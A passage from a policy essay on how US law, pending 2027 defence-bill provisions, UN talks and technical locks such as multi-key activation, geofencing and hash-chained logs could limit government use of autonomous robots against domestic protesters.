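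None of this would affect a robot that a civilian agency buys for itself. To cover those robots, Congress would need a rule that governs the act, whichever agency carries it out. For example, it could bar federal agencies from using a machine to stop, search, detain or use force on a person unless a named officer has decided to do so in that case. The rule would cover soldiers, immigration police and contractors alike, and one person would again be able to refuse. That person might still approve requests without much thought, as when Detroit police arrested a man after a false face match.

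States and cities can write such rules for their own police. North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones. The original bill would have banned all weapons, but after a police association lobbied, the legislature exempted less-lethal ones such as tear gas, which police would be likely to use on a protest. California requires local governments to approve military equipment, which led to a public dispute in San Francisco over robots that could kill. A state could also restrict its own National Guard, but in 2024 Nunn found that no state had adopted an equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act.

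Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, however, a city cannot regulate how the Army or a federal agency carries out its lawful duties. San Francisco could ban its police from using armed robots, but the ban would not stop federal forces from using them in the city. The city could still refuse to let its own officers help.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, and LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it one of the strongest tools Congress has for shaping AI policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for 2027 by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who told troops in 2025 that they could refuse illegal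 orders.

Kelly's language requires the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that people in command can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". His original bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines this as a person's ability to understand the setting in which a weapon operates, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The ability to intervene is required only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer that built a weapon with no way to intervene could argue that intervention did not suit the design.

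O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the amendment would effectively override the White House's June order to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If the final text keeps that qualifier, their claim is too strong.

Kelly's bill does not mention domestic use. It covers "kinetic lethal or non-lethal military force", which would include a robot that shoves protesters, though a lawyer could dispute whether an irritant spray is "kinetic". Its reference to applicable law would include the Posse Comitatus Act. The bill lets operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal", but it gives no such protection to an operator who doubts that an order is lawful.

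Coons and Reed's bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, addresses domestic use more directly. It would forbid the defense secretary to use AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people in the United States without a warrant. The bill exempts unarmed machines from its testing and review requirements but apparently not from this prohibition, so using an Army robot to follow and film protesters without a warrant could violate it.

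Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's version as a ban. Coons and Reed's wording is weaker because it exempts activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law" and anything another statute allows. A president who invoked the Insurrection Act would probably claim both exemptions. The Arms Control Association also considers the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

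Coons and Reed's proposal would let the Pentagon use some weapons without continuous human monitoring. The secretary would have to determine that these weapons are safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notify the congressional defence committees, and wait 30 days for any committee to object. A secretary might ignore an objection, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as intended, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

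Other members have introduced rival bills. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set its own design and safety requirements, and Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".

The committee's bill has made little progress since June. A Senate motion to begin debating it failed on 14 July by a vote of 50 to 46, because it needed 60 votes to pass (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). That version would require updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*).

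The authorization act appears not to have become law by early December 2026, so negotiators could still drop Kelly's language. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number.

### Locks on the machines

Forethought suggests several technical and procedural safeguards that would make it harder to use autonomous weapons against a government's domestic opponents. It doesn't explain how these safeguards would operate or fail.

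The law could require several officials to approve each deployment. A robot would stay inactive until it received an order stating the place, task and end time, and verified that, say, three people had signed it with separate digital keys. A similar rule prevents any one officer from launching American nuclear missiles alone, but the president can still order a launch without anyone's consent.

The robots' lock would have the same weakness if the president could dismiss all three signatories. If each signatory would block an unlawful order half the time and they decide independently, one such order in eight gets through, but half get through if all three rely on the same White House lawyer.

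Making the robots require a signature from someone outside the executive branch would add the most protection. There is a precedent in the Militia Act of 1792, which required a judge to notify the president before he could call out the militia to enforce federal law. But whoever controls the robots' software updates could change whose signatures they accept.

The law could cap the number of robots that each commander's credentials can activate, which would bring back some of the people whom machines replaced. With a limit of ten, a force of 2,000 robots would need 200 commanders, any of whom could refuse. The cap would work best against repression on a national scale. A plotter who wanted 300 robots inside a parliament for one night would need only 30 officers and could choose them carefully. The cap would also fail if officers each followed instructions from AI planning software to activate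 ten robots at midnight, without knowing what the others were doing.

A robot with a geographic lock compares its position with a stored map and disables its weapons outside the permitted area. An Army robot might work abroad and on American bases but not in American cities. However, whoever maintains the map may have reasons to loosen it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DJI replaced the automatic no-fly zones on its consumer drones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. The government could also turn civilian land into military installations, where the lock would let the robots work. It has already done this with land at the Mexican border. False satellite signals could defeat the lock, and an enemy who jammed the signals in wartime might disable the whole force, so the Army would want an override.

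Tamper-evident logs would not stop a robot, but would make its use hard to hide. For each entry *e*, the software computes a short code *h* from the entry and the code before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

*H* is a hash function, a calculation that gives a completely different result if the input changes even slightly. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later code. If the Pentagon held all the codes, it could rewrite the entry and recompute them. To prevent this, the robot would send its latest code to a court or a congressional committee every few minutes. The recipient could later check the full log against those codes without having seen any secrets before then. Missing codes would also be a warning.

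The log would preserve a false report that the crowd was armed, and it would omit orders given by other means. The log's recipients would also need the power and the will to act on it. A court usually has to wait for a lawsuit, and the president's party may control a committee. Forethought therefore suggests that software flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, perhaps one like the secret court that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance.

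Current reporting is far slower than this. The 2025 defence bill requires a yearly report to Congress on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons (DefenseScoop, 2024). Kelly's bill would require records of how a weapon selected its targets and what its operators did, but would not require the Pentagon to send them to anyone outside.

Congress could make it a crime to remove any of these locks. Federal prosecutors would have to enforce that law against their own government, as with the Posse Comitatus Act.

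### The United Nations talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed the subject since 2017. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a result. As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

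A new protocol to that convention would probably not protect protesters. The convention applies to armed conflicts, and its amended first article excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The UN General Assembly has a wider remit. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. These took place in New York in May 2025 and also considered human rights. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to cover law enforcement as well as war. Such a treaty could apply to police robots, but only in countries that ratified it, and the governments most likely to use robots against their own people have the least reason to ratify it.

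### The case against more locks

The strongest objection is that getting approval would take too long. A drone carrying explosives may reach a stadium in a minute or two, and no official could collect three signatures in that time. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this kind of risk when it insisted on a decision by the whole cabinet, but few governments would want to. The objection is sound for machines that intercept drones and missiles, which Coons and Reed's bill partly exempts, but weak for machines that clear crowds. Organizers often announce protests days ahead, and the operation in MacArthur Park in Los Angeles took weeks to plan.

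Foreign competition is a harder problem because the same robot may serve at home and in war. Every lock adds testing and cost, and gives an enemy something else to attack. Forethought concedes that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition", and favours safeguards that barely reduce military capability. A rule that restricts only what machines do to people inside the United States would meet that standard better than a lock on every weapon, because being able to clear an American square without human approval gives the military no advantage against China.

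Defenders of presidential flexibility can point to Little Rock in 1957, where nine Black students might have been kept out of school if Eisenhower had needed the Arkansas governor's consent to send troops. This is a good reason not to give governors a veto over deployments. Requiring a judge's approval would be safer, since a federal court had already ordered the school to admit the students. For real emergencies, Congress could let the president act alone for a day or two, after which the robots would have to stop unless a judge or Congress agreed. A president could still abuse that period, so the rules on what machines may do to people would have to apply from the start.

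### The robot on loan to immigration police

Suppose the Army lends immigration police a four-legged robot with a camera and an irritant spray. An officer takes it to a protest outside a federal building, where the robot picks out a man and pins him against a fence.

| Change in the law | Robot on loan from the Army | Same robot, bought by Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| A single statute on deployments | Little effect, because no troops deploy | No effect |
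| Nunn's changes to the Posse Comitatus Act | The loan counts as support, but section 272 permits it | No effect |
| Section 275 extended to machines | The Army may not lend it for this use | No effect |
| Kelly's bill | The Army must acquire a robot with controls and records, subject to the bill's qualifiers | No effect |
| Codes from the robot's log sent to a court | The log can show who assigned its task, unless someone removed the lock before the loan | The same, if the law covers civilian agencies |
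| A named officer must decide on each stop and use of force | Pinning the man was unlawful | Pinning the man was unlawful |

The Senate's defence bill, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), might also affect the loan. One section is headed "Prohibition on provision of support to Department of Homeland Security". The prohibition is probably narrower than it sounds, because it appears among rules on budgets and audits, and other sections are written as if military help to the department will continue. Another section would require a report to Congress every six months on military property transferred to police and other agencies. That report might reveal a robot that the Army gave away, but not necessarily one that it lent.

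Congress could stop the loan most simply by adding a sentence to section 275. But the department could then buy its own robot from the same manufacturer, so the rule about a named officer matters more. That rule would also need a remedy that makes the department responsible for its machines. Otherwise, the officer at the protest could say that the robot acted without approval, and the man against the fence would have nobody to sue.
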